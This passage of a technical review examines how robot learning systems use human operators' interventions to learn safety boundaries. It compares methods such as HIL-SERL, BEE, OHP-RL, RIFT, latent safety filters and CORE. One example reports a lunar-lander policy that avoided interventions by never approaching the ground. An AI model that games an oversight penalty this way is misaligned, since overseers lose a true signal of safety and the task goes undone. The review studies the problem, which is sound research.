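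The accurate size judgements are hard to reconcile with the camera experiments, and the difference may come from the equipment or how the researchers asked the question. Either mistake has the same effect on the safety boundary, because an impassable gap is labelled passable. Even when operators correctly judge whether they could drive through a gap, their answer describes their own steering, not the robot's policy.

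### A wrong idea of how the robot moves

An operator who watches a robot approach an obstacle has to guess how quickly it can turn or brake. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to infer that guess from when people intervene. They assume that an operator uses a rough mental model of the robot to judge which states are still recoverable, and intervenes when the robot reaches the edge of that set of states. An operator who underestimates how quickly the robot can turn will therefore intervene too early.

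For each mental model on a list of candidates, the software calculates the safety margin that the supervisor would have seen at every intervention. If the supervisor always means to step in at the same margin, with some random error, the right model is the one that makes these margins most alike. The method treats the errors as following a bell curve and picks the model that makes the observed interventions most probable.

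The robot braking before a drop gives a small example. It can really brake at 2 m/s². Suppose an operator stops it 0.6 m from the drop at a speed of 1 m/s, 2.1 m away at 2 m/s, and 4.4 m away at 3 m/s. The table shows how much room would be left after an emergency stop under three assumptions about the brakes:

| Braking that the operator may assume | Room left at 1 m/s | At 2 m/s | At 3 m/s | Standard deviation |
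|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | −0.10 m | 0.09 m |
| 2 m/s² (the true value) | 0.35 m | 1.10 m | 2.15 m | 0.74 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0.48 m | 1.60 m | 3.28 m | 1.15 m |

The first row fits best. This operator behaves as if the brakes were half as strong as they are and keeps almost no extra margin. If the software had assumed that the operator knew the true braking force and was just nervous, it would have estimated a fixed margin of 1.2 m, which is far more than the operator wanted at low speed and too little at high speed.

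In the experiment, participants first drove a simulated car for a minute, then watched cars head towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. They intervened 440 times, and in 397 of those cases the car could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. The other 43 interventions came too late to guarantee that the car would avoid the obstacle. If a learning system had marked the state at every intervention as unsafe, 90% of the marks would have been false alarms.

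McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people and analysed 11. Their rules excluded anyone whose estimated safe region extended beyond the robot's true one, so the experiment can't show how common overconfidence is or that people are usually too cautious.

The researchers then tested whether robots that respect a supervisor's mental model would cause fewer needless interventions. Each participant supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had a 20% chance of not noticing an obstacle, and the supervisor had to guess from its movements whether it had. The robots turned away from the obstacles they noticed at the edge of one of three safe regions:

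| Safe region used by the robots | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| True region, from the robot's real dynamics | 12.54 |
| Region estimated from the supervisor's interventions | 7.31 |
| True dynamics, with the obstacles' size doubled | 4.68 |

Matching the supervisor's expectations clearly helped, but so did giving every obstacle more room. The difference between the two approaches was not statistically significant, so the test does not show that a designer gains anything by modelling each supervisor separately.

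### Stepping in late and correcting badly

An intervention may also be a poor guide to danger because the operator was reacting to something other than danger. The eight people described in the section on interventions tended to take over a simulated robot arm when it stopped making progress. *Q-OIL* analyses 24 training runs by these people, about 200,000 steps in all, and compares their decisions with those of a well-trained reference policy.

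Just before a person took over, the robot's chosen action was about as good, relative to the best available one, as at other times, but its recent progress had levelled off or reversed. This may be partly because participants were supposed to step in when the robot's behaviour looked unsuccessful or too slow, and because the tasks had no drop to avoid or fragile object to protect.

Takeovers were hard to predict, even with recent progress taken into account. The best rule predicted 61% of them in recordings that weren't used to develop it, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the robot's current action predicted 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct.

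The corrections were often poor, although all eight participants were used to driving robots remotely. By the reference policy's estimate, an action taken during an intervention led to a path 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times in complete demonstrations. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

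These numbers measure progress, and a clumsy recovery can still be safe. But they cast doubt on the common shortcut of assuming that the operator's action is better than the alternatives. Spencer and colleagues' method, for example, favours cost functions that rate it that way. If people's safety judgements were no better than their task judgements here, that rating would be wrong in at least three corrections out of ten.

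The timing of a correction can mislead in both directions. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and people could push it at any time. Many waited until near the end of the movement. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers did not analyse them separately.

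Waiting had little consequence for these participants, because a misplaced block does no damage. A late stop matters more near a drop. If a robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and the operator reacts one second late, the software records the danger half a metre too close to the edge, and the boundary it learns will allow the robot to drive half a metre too far.

Wang and colleagues also mention their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. This could be a problem for a system that keeps retraining, because as the robot's driving improves, its operator may stop it in states they used to accept. The boundary would then tighten even though the hazards hadn't changed.

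The researchers tried to predict the first correction in each run from seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal and how well its path matched an efficient one. These features predicted corrections better than efficiency alone, and leaving out the distance to the goal usually improved the predictions. People seem to react more to a history of odd movement than to the robot's position at one moment.

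Timing also helped the software guess early on where a person was trying to move the arm, except when the data included the very latest corrections. It did not help locate the goal more precisely after the person let go. In this simple task, the place of release already indicated the goal, so timing might help more in other tasks. Until someone shows that it does, the timing of a stop is better evidence that something was wrong than of exactly where the danger began.

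### Lapses of attention and disagreement

Methods that treat an operator's silence as approval depend on the operator paying attention throughout. Lapses may be more common late in a shift, or when the robot has made no mistakes for hours.

Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, list fatigue, stress and loss of concentration among the causes of changing human performance. They suggest measuring these effects in virtual reality, where a lapse can't hurt anyone, and using eye tracking to follow a person's attention. This is a position paper without measurements, so it gives no error rate for tired operators. Eye tracking could also be applied to labelling. When the operator isn't looking at the robot, the software can leave the robot's states unlabelled instead of counting them as safe.

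Even attentive people disagree about what is safe. In the experiment by McPherson and colleagues, three participants' estimated safe regions resembled the robot's true region, and three resembled the one with doubled obstacles. The other five led to a different kind of path, with gradual turns that began early. All eleven participants had practised with the same simulated car for one minute. If people from different groups supervised a robot on successive days, they could label the same state safe one day and unsafe the next.

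Eder and colleagues note that demonstrations vary between operators and between one operator's attempts at the same task. A designer who uses only one operator won't see the differences between operators, but the learned boundary will still depend on which operator they chose.

### Modelling the noise and asking more people

Random errors are the easiest to deal with. If an operator means to stop the robot at a certain margin but sometimes misses it, the software can estimate the average margin and the typical error. McPherson and colleagues suggest that robots turn away two standard deviations before the average, which would avoid over 97% of the states at which the operator had intervened. In the braking example, this means keeping about 0.22 m in reserve, based on how the operator believes the brakes work.

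Averaging people's estimates doesn't help if the average itself is wrong. The participants in Weidensager and colleagues' study made both random and systematic errors. Their estimates of distance in metres averaged 99.3% of the true value, with a standard deviation of 22.2%. If the errors are independent, averaging four people's estimates would halve that scatter. But when the same people judged gaps, most of their mistakes went in one direction, so averaging would not have removed them.

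A vote can make such an error worse. The next table takes the error rates from the 56 cm and 65 cm gaps and assumes that people err independently:

| Who decides | Accepts the 56 cm gap (too narrow) | Refuses the 65 cm gap (wide enough) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 62.5% | 4.7% |
| Majority of three | 68% | 0.6% |
| Majority of five | 72% | 0.1% |
| All three must accept | 24% | 13% |
| All five must accept | 10% | 21% |

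If most people misjudge a gap that is too narrow, a majority vote is more likely to accept it as the group grows. Requiring everyone to agree that the gap is safe removes many of the missed hazards but causes more false alarms. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because people's errors aren't independent. If a low camera makes the gap look wide to one person, it will make it look wide to the others too.

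The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which the last section applied to blind spots, can also estimate how reliable each of several people is and weight their labels accordingly. But it bases these estimates on patterns of agreement, without knowing the correct labels. If four people share an illusion and a fifth doesn't, it may rate the fifth as the unreliable one.

### Checking labels against outcomes

A label is more trustworthy if someone has tested it. An operator's claim that a step is safe is easy to test in principle, by having the robot climb it carefully or by simulating the climb. A claim that a state is dangerous is harder to test, because once the operator stops the robot, no one finds out what would have happened. McPherson and colleagues could count needless interventions only because their simulation recorded which obstacles the robots had noticed.

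For a real robot, the software could save the state at each stop and continue the run in a simulator. If the simulated robot recovers every time, even with poor grip and weak brakes, the stop was probably too cautious. If it crashes, the result is less clear, because a simulation that assumes poor grip and weak brakes also produces crashes in runs that would have ended well on the real robot.

The skilled operator's label has to be checked using the robot's own policy. Eder and colleagues note that in learning from demonstration generally, the learned movement may differ enough from the original that someone has to repeat the safety assessment. They cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because the hand and grip were different.

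*Q-OIL* uses doubtful corrections without relying on them completely. Its learning method keeps two estimates of how good each action is. One uses only the task's rewards, and the other adds a bonus for actions that a person took during an intervention, which encourages the robot to try them. When the researchers merged the two estimates, the bonus spread back to the states before the intervention, so the software learned to favour the behaviour that had made the person step in.

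The method, which keeps the estimates apart, did better than five alternatives when four people supervised it on two simulated tasks. In tests with artificial supervisors, copying the corrections was competitive when the supervisor was perfect but fell behind as the corrections got worse. A safety function could keep a similar separation, with one estimate based on observed outcomes and another that also includes the operator's opinions. Where the two estimates differ, the robot would need a test to settle which is right. This is an extrapolation, because *Q-OIL* deals with task success rather than safety.

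It would also be sensible to test operators before using their labels, by showing them a few gaps of known width and asking which ones the robot could fit through. An operator who accepts a 51 cm gap for a robot 58 cm wide has a measurable bias, which the designer can correct for or try to reduce with more practice.

Asking operators how sure they are is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. Weidensager and colleagues gave their participants a visual aid for judging distance. The aid had no significant effect on accuracy, but 11 of the 16 participants felt that it had helped, and the researchers suspect that it created false confidence.

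### Letting a physical model overrule the operator

When the robot can measure the gap, it does not need to rely on anyone's eyesight. If a laser measures the gap at 56 cm and the robot is 60 cm wide, the software should reject the label "passable", no matter how many people agree on it.

McPherson and colleagues describe a broader form of this veto. Before fitting a supervisor's mental model, the software can rule out every candidate in which the robot is more agile than it really is. The estimated safe region can then be too small but not too large. In the braking example, the software would exclude the row with 4 m/s², even if that row best fitted an operator's late stops.

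The veto is only as reliable as the physical model, and correcting a faulty model is one of the main reasons for involving an operator. If a cautious simulator could reject every "safe" label that contradicted its predictions, no demonstration would ever remove a false alarm. The veto should therefore be limited to quantities that the robot measures well, such as its own width, and to labels that someone gave just by looking. If the robot has completed a run that the simulator predicted was impossible, that run is evidence against the simulator, and the software should keep it.

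The opposite veto, in which the model removes an operator's warning, is riskier because the operator may have noticed something the sensors missed. A designer could allow it only when the model can check the operator's stated reason. For example, the model can check "It won't stop in time" if the brakes and the surface are known, but checking "The ground looks soft" requires a robot that can measure the ground.

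Some evidence from driving suggests that a machine can usefully overrule people. Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues (2011), in *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, tested a remotely driven robot on an obstacle course with and without driving assistance. With assistance, operators hit fewer obstacles but took longer to finish. A mistaken veto over labels could do more lasting harm than a mistake in this kind of assistance, because the veto affects every later decision rather than just how the robot moves at that moment.

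### When the person's opinion is part of what "safe" means

All of this assumes that the operator is judging a fact that doesn't depend on their opinion. That is right for a gap or a drop, but less so when a robot works close to people. If a robot arm always passes 20 cm from a worker's face and never touches them, the worker may still call it unsafe, and it would be odd to dismiss that judgement as a false alarm.

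Eder and colleagues argue that a robot working beside people must meet their expectations to be trusted. They also point out that the force and effect of a contact can vary greatly from person to person, so a robot may need a calibration phase for each person it works with. On this view, operators can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. The five participants in McPherson and colleagues' experiment whose regions led to early, gradual turns may have preferred movements that are easy to read.

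The same experiment gives this defence only weak support. Participants did not report significantly more trust in robots that used the participants' own estimated regions than in robots that used the true one. They also did not prefer their own region to the one with doubled obstacles. With 11 people, the study could easily have missed a modest preference, and the cars were simulated, so nobody was in physical danger.

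Discomfort can also rest on a factual mistake. A worker who thinks the arm takes a metre to stop may be comfortable at 20 cm after seeing it stop within a few centimetres. Recording comfort and physical danger as separate boundaries would therefore help. Measurements and test runs can correct the danger boundary, but the designer has to ask the people who work beside the robot about the comfort boundary, and ask them again once they are used to it.

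## Should a correction change the safety boundary or the robot's policy?

Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table and its elbow is about to hit a wine glass. The operator takes over, lifts the elbow over the glass and hands control back. The software can use a recording of this intervention to correct a separate safety function, which then filters the actions of any policy. Alternatively, it can train the policy on the recording, without an explicit boundary, so that the arm learns to lift its elbow.

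### The case for each design

A separate safety function can be reused across tasks. If it rejects movements that would hit a glass, it can protect the glass while the arm clears, sets or wipes the table. Engineers can also test it without moving the robot, by giving it recorded scenes and counting the hazards it misses. A policy network, by contrast, learns to avoid glasses and grip plates in the same network, and the next round of training may change both.

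Reuse has limits, though. Feldman and colleagues' statistical guarantee, for example, covers only runs like those that produced the operator's stops, and a new policy may fail in different places.

The best argument for training the policy is that nobody has to choose which measurements matter. Ertle had to put markers on an iron, and in Xie and colleagues' method a designer has to list the terms of the constraint. A policy that works from camera images can learn from a takeover without such a list. It also learns what to do instead of the unsafe action, whereas a filter may only stop the motion, as it did with the ball in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

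### How HIL-SERL uses a takeover

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, the usual reference point for training a policy this way. A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot arm then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when necessary.

The software stores demonstrations and practice data separately. In this kind of learning, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *BEE*, every step goes into the practice store, and the steps corrected during a takeover also go into the demonstration store. Each training batch draws equally from both stores, so a few minutes of human control can count as much as an hour of practice.

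From these batches, the software learns the value of each action:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The reward *r* is 1 when an image classifier judges the task complete and 0 otherwise, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula represents danger. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the arm will finish in 50 steps has a value of about 0.61. Unless the classifier also checks the glass beside the arm, that value is the same whether the glass is intact or broken.

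HIL-SERL learned tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard in 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, with near-perfect success on almost all of them. On average, its success rate was about twice that of imitation learning from the same amount of human data. For tasks with contact, a low-level controller provided safety during practice by limiting the commands sent to the arm. The operator's corrections changed the policy but not those limits.

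### BEE: staying close to consistent corrections

BEE starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA can do most of a long task but may miss a socket by a few millimetres. BEE leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the VLA's movements.

At each takeover, BEE stores the state, the VLA's proposed action and the operator's action. An earlier method, RLT, overwrites the proposal with the correction. Because BEE keeps both, it can learn how a person would change a given proposal. A *correction model* predicts the average change in each dimension of the action, such as each joint, and how much people's changes vary. The new policy should then satisfy

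ρ = (1/D) × Σ ((aᵢ − âᵢ) / σᵢ)² ≤ ε

where *D* is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the policy's action in dimension *i*, âᵢ is the predicted human action and σᵢ is the predicted spread.

Suppose a two-joint arm's corrections have a spread of 0.5 in the first joint and 1.5 in the second. If the policy differs from the predicted correction by 0.5 in the first joint alone, ρ is 0.5, which exceeds BEE's limit of 0.3. The same difference in the second joint alone gives a ρ of about 0.06, which is allowed. Within the limit, training favors actions more likely to complete the task and also penalizes straying from the VLA's proposal.

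Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of episodes, 90 on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. The intervention rate is the share of control steps that the operator took over during online training.

| Task | VLA alone: success | RLT: success | RLT: intervention rate | BEE: success | BEE: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 22.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
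| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 62.1% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 85.3% | 90% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 26.2% | 90% | 27.4% |

The stored proposal was essential. When the researchers hid it from the correction model, BEE did worse on the snack task than a version with no correction model.

They also tried HIL-SERL on the snack and bowl tasks. It never succeeded, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier results, because HIL-SERL trains its policy from scratch and a few dozen episodes are too few for tasks lasting up to a minute. BEE's VLA had already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task.

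BEE enforces its limit on ρ with a penalty that grows when the policy breaks the limit, so the limit is not a safety boundary. The share of violations settled well above zero during training. The limit is also strict where people's corrections agree, which may not be where the danger is. Suppose operators steer around a glass by moving 1 unit left half the time and 1 unit right the other half, from the same state and proposal. The average correction is zero and the spread is 1, so a policy that drives straight into the glass has a ρ of zero and satisfies the limit.

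### OHP-RL: learning from the rejected action

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats an operator's takeover as a comparison between two actions. In one task, an arm has to press a bell from above, because a push from the side can tip the bell over. When the operator corrects a sideways approach, the software stores the operator's action as preferred and the policy's action as rejected.

Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training then reduces

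β(s) × (distance to the preferred action − distance to the rejected action)

The *gate* β(s) determines how strongly the preference counts in each state. In states from the policy's own driving, training pushes the gate towards zero. In takeover states, its target is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

where *A* is the estimated value of the operator's action minus that of the policy's current action. The preference therefore fades as the policy improves, and a poor human correction gets less weight.

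After training, the arm worked alone on three real tasks:

| Method | Press the bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI also learns from imperfect takeovers but partly imitates them. OHP-RL's advantage over SiLRI is clear only on the ball task. Mo and colleagues plot operator effort during training and report that OHP-RL needed less intervention than the other methods, but they don't give a total.

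In another test, operators on the sandbag task only moved the arm away from unsafe regions, without steering it back towards the desired path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Corrections that only protect teach the policy less about the task, so judging a method only by its success rate gives operators a reason to help with the task even when their job is to prevent harm.

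On the bell task, the gate was highest near the bell, where a sideways approach is most dangerous. But its target depends on task value, so a high gate means the operator's action looks more likely to succeed. If tipping the bell over still counted as success, the gate might not react to it.

A gate trained to predict takeovers comes closer to a warning system. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two ways to label the training data for such a gate. A gate trained on states during corrections didn't activate in any of 10 runs without an operator, probably because the robot is already somewhere else once a person has taken over. A gate trained on the states just before corrections activated in all 10. Even this better gate recognised only 17 of 36 new takeovers in a marker-insertion task, so as a safety function it would miss more than half of the situations the operator reacted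 to.

### Treating an intervention as a cost

A simpler approach, used by an earlier method called RLIF, penalizes the policy by 1 for every intervention and trains it to keep the total low. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out what this goal leaves undecided.

A policy can be described by how often it visits each pair of state and action. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. The expected number of interventions is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest expected interventions fill one face of the polytope. This face shrinks to a single point if the operator objects to every action except the best one, but it is large and contains many useless policies if the operator objects to only one dangerous action.

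In one simulation, a lunar lander triggered an intervention if it descended too quickly near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

The researchers' own method, RIFT, also keeps the new policy π close to an earlier policy π₀ that knows something about the task. It maximises

Σ γᵗ × (−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀))

where φ is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old one's, and ω sets the price of departing. When ω is very small, the policy avoids interventions first and then follows the old policy's preferences among what remains.

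For example, suppose the old policy makes one choice per run. It drives to the goal 60% of the time, waits 10% of the time and drives off an edge 30% of the time, and the operator objects only to driving off the edge. Under RLIF's rule, driving to the goal and waiting are equally good, so the new policy does each 50% of the time. RIFT's rule keeps their old proportions, so the new policy drives to the goal 86% of the time and waits 14% of the time.

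RIFT did consistently better than RLIF in simulation, especially when interventions gave little information about the task and the old policy was good. It also worked with delayed and random interventions. But if the old policy contained no information beyond the interventions, RIFT barely improved on that policy's success rate of nearly 50%. The simulations used trained policies and simple rules instead of human operators, so the results don't cover human lapses or nervousness.

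The theory suggests that interventions are better at ruling out behaviour than at choosing it. It excludes even an action the operator accepts if that action makes a later intervention unavoidable, much as Hans and colleagues exclude actions that lead to supercritical states. These exclusions resemble a safety boundary, although RIFT stores them in the policy. However, the cost is based on what the operator does, so a hazard nobody notices adds no penalty, and a needless stop adds the same penalty as a real rescue.

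### Success, effort and harm

A robot can become less safe even as its success rate rises and its operator intervenes less often. Suppose an arm puts away glasses in 100 runs, needs 30 takeovers and breaks one glass. After more training, it needs only five takeovers in 100 runs but breaks three glasses, because the operator has stopped expecting trouble.

The intervention rate also measures only part of the operator's effort. If training episodes on the snack task lasted 30 to 60 seconds, BEE's rate of 17% would mean about 6 to 12 minutes of manual control over its 70 online episodes, and RLT's 62.1% would mean about 22 to 43 minutes. But with either method, the operator had to watch for the whole 35 to 70 minutes. The operator had also recorded about 20 episodes of corrections in advance, and pressed a button to mark each success.

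A low intervention rate can even accompany a worse policy. On phone charging, DAgger, a method that imitates corrections, had an intervention rate of 7.8%, below BEE's 12.2%, but it reduced the VLA's success rate from 90% to 63%. Zhao and colleagues warn that these intervention rates aren't directly comparable.

The published results for BEE and OHP-RL don't include counts of collisions, broken objects or excessive forces. Zhao and colleagues' operator stepped in when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from, but such failures include a charger missing its socket, which need not be dangerous. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which describes a similar method, also lists success, human intervention and efficiency as its measures. These methods may well reduce harm, because fewer bad movements should mean fewer accidents, but the published numbers don't show that they do.

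The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warns against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. It sorts safety evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results, and finds limited evidence for methods that build safety into the policy.

### Safety filters that work from images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety function that uses camera images instead of hand-chosen measurements. It relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how actions change that state.

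A classifier ℓ learns from labelled images to give a positive score to safe latent states and a negative one to visible failures, such as sweets spilled from a bag. The software then calculates

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of the average V(z′) }

Here *z* is the current latent state and *z′* is a predicted next one. The equation has almost the same form as Hans and colleagues' equation for the lowest future reward, except that it averages over possible next states instead of using the worst one. If the arm has yanked the bag so hard that every action leads to a spill, V is negative even though no sweets have fallen yet. The filter keeps the policy's action while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the best predicted outcome.

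The operator would label only the visible failures, and the software would work out which earlier states made them unavoidable. This division of labour could suit an operator, because people misjudge how quickly a robot can brake or turn but can easily see that a bag has spilled.

Nakamura and colleagues counted harmful events and found that the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation policy alone. On a real robot arm, the same filter corrected a person operating it, made a poor policy safer and didn't hinder a good one. These results from the arm support the argument for reuse.

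The world model still needs varied training data, which may have to include failures. Even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. As the maze with the missing block showed, a filter also can't react to information that the compression has discarded. Mootz and colleagues compare designs that address this by including safety labels in the world model's training or by training a second encoder on those labels alone. An operator's corrections could be used in either kind of training.

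Other filters make the constraint easier to change. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is in use, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses written constraints. These methods need labels too. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) takes its labels from a simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

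### Letting a vision-language model write the rules

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, might provide some of the constraints instead of a person. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, test this with a system called CORE:

1. The model looks at the robot's camera image and writes simple rules, such as "safe: on the floor" and "unsafe: between the traffic cones".
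2. Another network finds the floor and the cones in the image, and depth measurements place the safe and unsafe regions on a map.
3. The distance to the edge of the safe region becomes a control barrier function, which filters the robot's commands.

In simulated tests, half the tasks sent the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as past a line of cones. The other half were harmless and checked for false alarms. The table shows how often each system stopped the unsafe tasks and allowed the safe ones:

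| Source of the rules | Unsafe tasks stopped | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules given in advance | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CORE, from the camera images | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Language model, before seeing the site | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

On a real four-legged robot, CORE handled 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and 13 of 15 safe ones correctly. Most errors came from misjudging where a hazard was or failing to detect it.

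In simulation, the model sometimes recognised a hazard too late. It took 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 2 metres in that time. On a set of 100 images, it identified the unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. The map also marks a spot as safe if at least half the observations there were classified as safe, so a hazard that the model recognises only 40% of the time can disappear from the map.

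Ravichadran and colleagues derive a guarantee that 90% of runs will be safe if their estimate of how often the system detects hazards is right. They take the 28 successes in 30 runs as support. But two failures in 30 are also compatible with a failure rate of about 20%, and the runs repeated only six tasks.

The barrier function uses only distance, which failed for the robot braking before a drop. Distance is enough here because CORE's equations assume the robot can change speed instantly. The researchers say fast driving would need a more detailed model.

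CORE could save an operator from having to explain traffic cones and wet-floor signs, but it can't replace what the operator knows about a particular place, such as which patches of grass hide a hole.

### Spreading a few corrections to new scenes

OopsieRecover keeps the operator but tries to get more from each correction. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, have the operator take over and also describe the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the recording and the description into a short program:

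cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, such as the mug's tilt, and the task term rewards progress.

The software then checks the program against the recording. The cost must be higher before the takeover than during it, and the program must trigger at least once before the takeover. If either check fails, the model revises the program. During later runs, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements, and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

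This combines parts of both designs. The correction stays outside the policy, where an engineer can read it, but it guides the robot towards a better movement instead of only blocking a bad one.

In a simulated coffee-mug task, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a version of HG-DAgger given at least as many. On real tasks with three to six corrections each, OopsieRecover averaged 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next best method.

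Bahety and colleagues also tested one kind of harm directly by giving the system a single correction about not hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, then deliberately driving the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The program triggered and prevented the collision every time. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the test didn't measure how often the program would trigger needlessly.

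The programs can't express contact forces or physical properties that the camera doesn't show. The method also can't help if every movement the VLA proposes is bad. If a program still fails its checks after the last permitted revision, the software keeps it. That may be acceptable for a rule about task progress, but a safety rule that fails should go back to the operator.

### Using one takeover for both

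A filter on its own can make the policy perform worse because, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out, the filter's changes can take a VLA away from the behaviour in its demonstrations. If a filter lifts the arm's elbow over the glass, the policy may never have encountered the arm in that position, and its next movement may be poor. The paper proposes training the policy on more varied demonstrations.

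An operator's takeover already contains such a demonstration, so it would make sense to split the recording. The movement towards the glass can serve as an unsafe example for the safety function, and the recovery can train the policy to continue from the raised position. When the operator takes over because progress is slow, the recording would train only the policy. Keeping the two uses separate also makes mistakes easier to undo. If it turns out that the elbow would have cleared the glass, an engineer can delete the unsafe label and keep the recovery.
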